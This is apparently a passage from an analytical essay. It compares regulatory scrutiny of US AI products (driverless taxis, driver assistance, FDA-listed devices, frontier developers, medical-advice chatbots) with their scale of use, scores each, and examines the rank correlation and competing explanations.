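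A driverless taxi company in California needs permits from two agencies. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it must test with a safety driver and then without one, for 50,000 miles in each phase. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, the software and the company's operations are safe. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists pilots separately from full deployment. Waymo needed seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides, according to CBT News.

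Once they are operating, the companies must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and get their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. They must report crashes, miles driven, system failures and every time someone has to retrieve a car stuck in traffic. Some of these rules are still being phased in.

Until April 2026, California required companies to report crashes of autonomous vehicles during testing but not during commercial service, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies continued to send the state reports for commercial vehicles anyway, and federal rules required crash reports in both cases. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about stuck cars only from social media and the news. This is a small example of governance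 weakening as deployment grows, and the state has now largely closed the gap.

The department has acted against two companies since it began issuing permits. It revoked Pony.ai's permit after a 2021 crash and Cruise's in 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company allegedly hid footage of the dragging from officials. The department could then only suspend or revoke permits, so it had handled Cruise's earlier problems by persuading the company to halve its fleet. It can now limit a fleet's size, area or hours itself. Driverless taxis in California therefore score 2 each for duties before launch, duties after launch and enforcement. They score only 1 for independent testing, because the companies test their own cars and officials review the results.

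Driver assistance scores 2. American carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet federal standards, and no standard sets how well a driver-assistance system must drive, so driver assistance gets 0 before launch and 0 for independent testing. It gets 1 because carmakers must report certain serious crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It gets another 1 because Tesla, under pressure from that agency, recalled more than 360,000 cars in February 2023 through a software update, as the system could break traffic laws at intersections.

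### The largest AI developers

US rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are instead strictest for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, also due to take effect at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require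 such audits.

The federal government has restricted model releases more than its formal policy provides for. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the testing is or what would make a model fail.

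The largest developers score 5. They get 1 for duties before launch, because state law requires them to publish documents but not to wait for approval. They get 1 for incident reports, 1 for government testing that is officially voluntary, and 2 for enforcement because of the Anthropic case. A developer below the thresholds scores 0. Character.AI has 20 million users but earned far too little to reach the revenue threshold. The laws' coverage therefore matches number of users only roughly, and a free product could become very popular before its maker reached the threshold.

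ChatGPT belongs in both the first and the last pair. It is subject to some of the strictest AI rules in the United States as a frontier model, but has almost no specific duties as a source of medical advice. This is because SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. One person who stays home with a heart attack on a chatbot's advice would not qualify as a catastrophe under the law. Whether governance is weak where deployment is large therefore depends on the kind of harm as well as the product.

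### The correlation in six cases

| Product | Deployment | Before launch | After launch | Independent testing | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, medical answers | 300 million people a week (ChatGPT alone) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI devices on the FDA's list | Unknown, perhaps 6.5 million people a week | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Driver assistance (Tesla) | 29 million miles a day | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
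| Driverless taxis (Waymo, scored on California's rules) | 0.55 million miles a day | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Largest AI developers, catastrophic risk | More than 300 million people a week | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Smaller AI developers, catastrophic risk | 20 million users (Character.AI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for exact opposites. The simplest version here compares products only within a field, which avoids converting between units such as miles and people. The orderings agree for the developers' pair, where the side with more users also has the higher governance score, and disagree for the other two pairs. Subtracting disagreements from agreements and dividing by the number of pairs gives (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33.

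Without the developers, the correlation would be −1. Changing the unit for driving reverses the sign. If the unit were miles driven with nobody supervising, Tesla's driver assistance would have none and Waymo would have 50 million a quarter. The driving pair would then agree, and the correlation would be +0.33. Total miles better measure how many people on the road are exposed to the software, while unsupervised miles better measure how far people depend on it alone.

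People per week is the most practical unit for comparing all six products. The largest developers rank first, ahead of chatbots answering medical questions, because ChatGPT's health users are only some of their users. Smaller developers come next, followed by medical devices, driver assistance and driverless taxis. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026. Waymo's passengers nationwide are therefore almost certainly fewer than Tesla's subscribers.

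Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of amounts, with tied products sharing an average rank. For these six products it is −0.44, but small changes move it a long way:

| Change | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.44 |
| Leave out driverless taxis | 0 |
| Leave out the largest developers | −0.87 |
| Count federal access as a license (2 points before launch) | −0.35 |
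| Count everyone whose body data a device checks | −0.26 |

The last change matters because FDA-authorized software includes the heart-rhythm alerts on Apple Watches, which run in the background for many people who never query them. If those people count as users, medical devices probably reach more people than the smaller developers do.

With only six cases, a correlation would have to be about −0.89 before statisticians would usually rule out chance. The cases are also not a random sample. A better study would take the most widely used AI products, whatever their category, and have several people score each one without knowing how many users it has. It would need about 85 products to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.3.

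### Why widely used products might have fewer duties

Even a solid negative correlation would not show that arbitrage caused it. Companies might choose more lightly regulated categories, as the first view holds. Heavy rules might instead keep products small, or the most common uses might carry less risk per use, giving lawmakers less reason to regulate them.

Tesla appears to have used human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area to put its service in a different regulatory category from driverless taxis. CBT News reports that Tesla called it a robotaxi service, although the drivers operated the cars with driver-assistance software. In Austin, where the rules are less extensive, the company ran a limited robotaxi service. But a human driver is also a real safeguard, and Tesla may have needed one because its software could not yet drive alone. Records of how often the drivers had to take over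 would help show which explanation is right. If they almost never had to, the rules would be the likelier reason for keeping them.

This explanation fits general chatbots less well. OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general product, and people then asked it health questions. OpenAI may still have worded its later health feature to avoid device rules, as Martin and Peile suspect. Drafts of its product descriptions and lists of functions it dropped after legal advice would show whether the rules influenced the design.

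Some companies say heavy rules hold their products back. Harrison.ai, which makes AI for radiology, asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some radiology AI devices from review before sale, in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It called the American route "burdensome and ill-suited" to AI, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The FDA refused in April 2026, citing uneven performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The FDA's log lists a further notice in September on exempting such devices.

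Waymo is evidence against this explanation. California describes its rules as the most comprehensive in the country, yet it accounted for 33.3 million of Waymo's roughly 50 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, compared with about 300 in Austin and 100 in Dallas. Waymo comes from California and would probably have started there under any rules, but strict regulation didn't stop it from growing. California requires 50,000 miles of driving for each test phase, which Waymo's whole fleet now covers in a little over two hours. Buying cars may limit its growth more, since Waymo is using part of $5 billion in new debt to expand its fleet.

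The FDA's TEMPO pilot, which lets selected makers launch before authorization, could provide a better test in health. The agency named participants in July and August 2026. If their products gain users much faster than similar products from applicants it rejected, the usual rules probably limit how many users such products reach. But the FDA may have picked the most promising applicants, so researchers would need to compare companies that barely got in with those that barely missed.

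The risk explanation is the most favorable to the current law. A mistake in explaining a lab result is usually less dangerous than missing a tumor on a scan, and an attentive driver can correct a car's mistake. But a small risk in a very widely used product can do more total harm than a larger risk in a rarely used one. If ChatGPT reaches 300 million people a week with health answers and devices reach 6.5 million, the devices would have to be about 46 times as dangerous per person to do the same total harm.

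Tesla reports one major crash for every 5.3 million miles driven with its system. At 29 million miles a day, that comes to about 500 major crashes a quarter. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6 per million miles, and the CPUC counts any contact, however minor. At the same rate nationwide, Waymo would have about 300 collisions a quarter, most of them minor. So driver assistance is almost certainly involved in a larger number of serious crashes than Waymo, even if it is safer per mile. It didn't necessarily cause them, because people driving the same distance without it would also have crashed. Tesla says they would have crashed eight times as often, but researchers dispute the comparison.

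Researchers would need to apply one definition of harm to both products in a pair to settle whether common uses carry less risk. For cars, regulators could ask for reports of every crash that caused an injury or set off an airbag, along with the miles driven on each type of road. For health, researchers could ask patients arriving at emergency departments whether they had consulted a chatbot, and compare its advice with the doctor's diagnosis. They would also need to study similar patients who had not used one, because people often ask a chatbot when they are already getting worse.

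A new duty on general chatbots could help distinguish the three explanations. A state could, for example, require any company whose chatbot answers more than a million health questions a month to report serious harm linked to its answers. If companies mainly choose lightly regulated categories, some would describe their products differently or split them up to stay under the threshold. If heavy rules keep products small, health use would grow more slowly in that state than in others. If common uses carry little risk, neither the products nor the growth in health use would change much, and independent reviewers of medical records would find few cases of harm per million questions.
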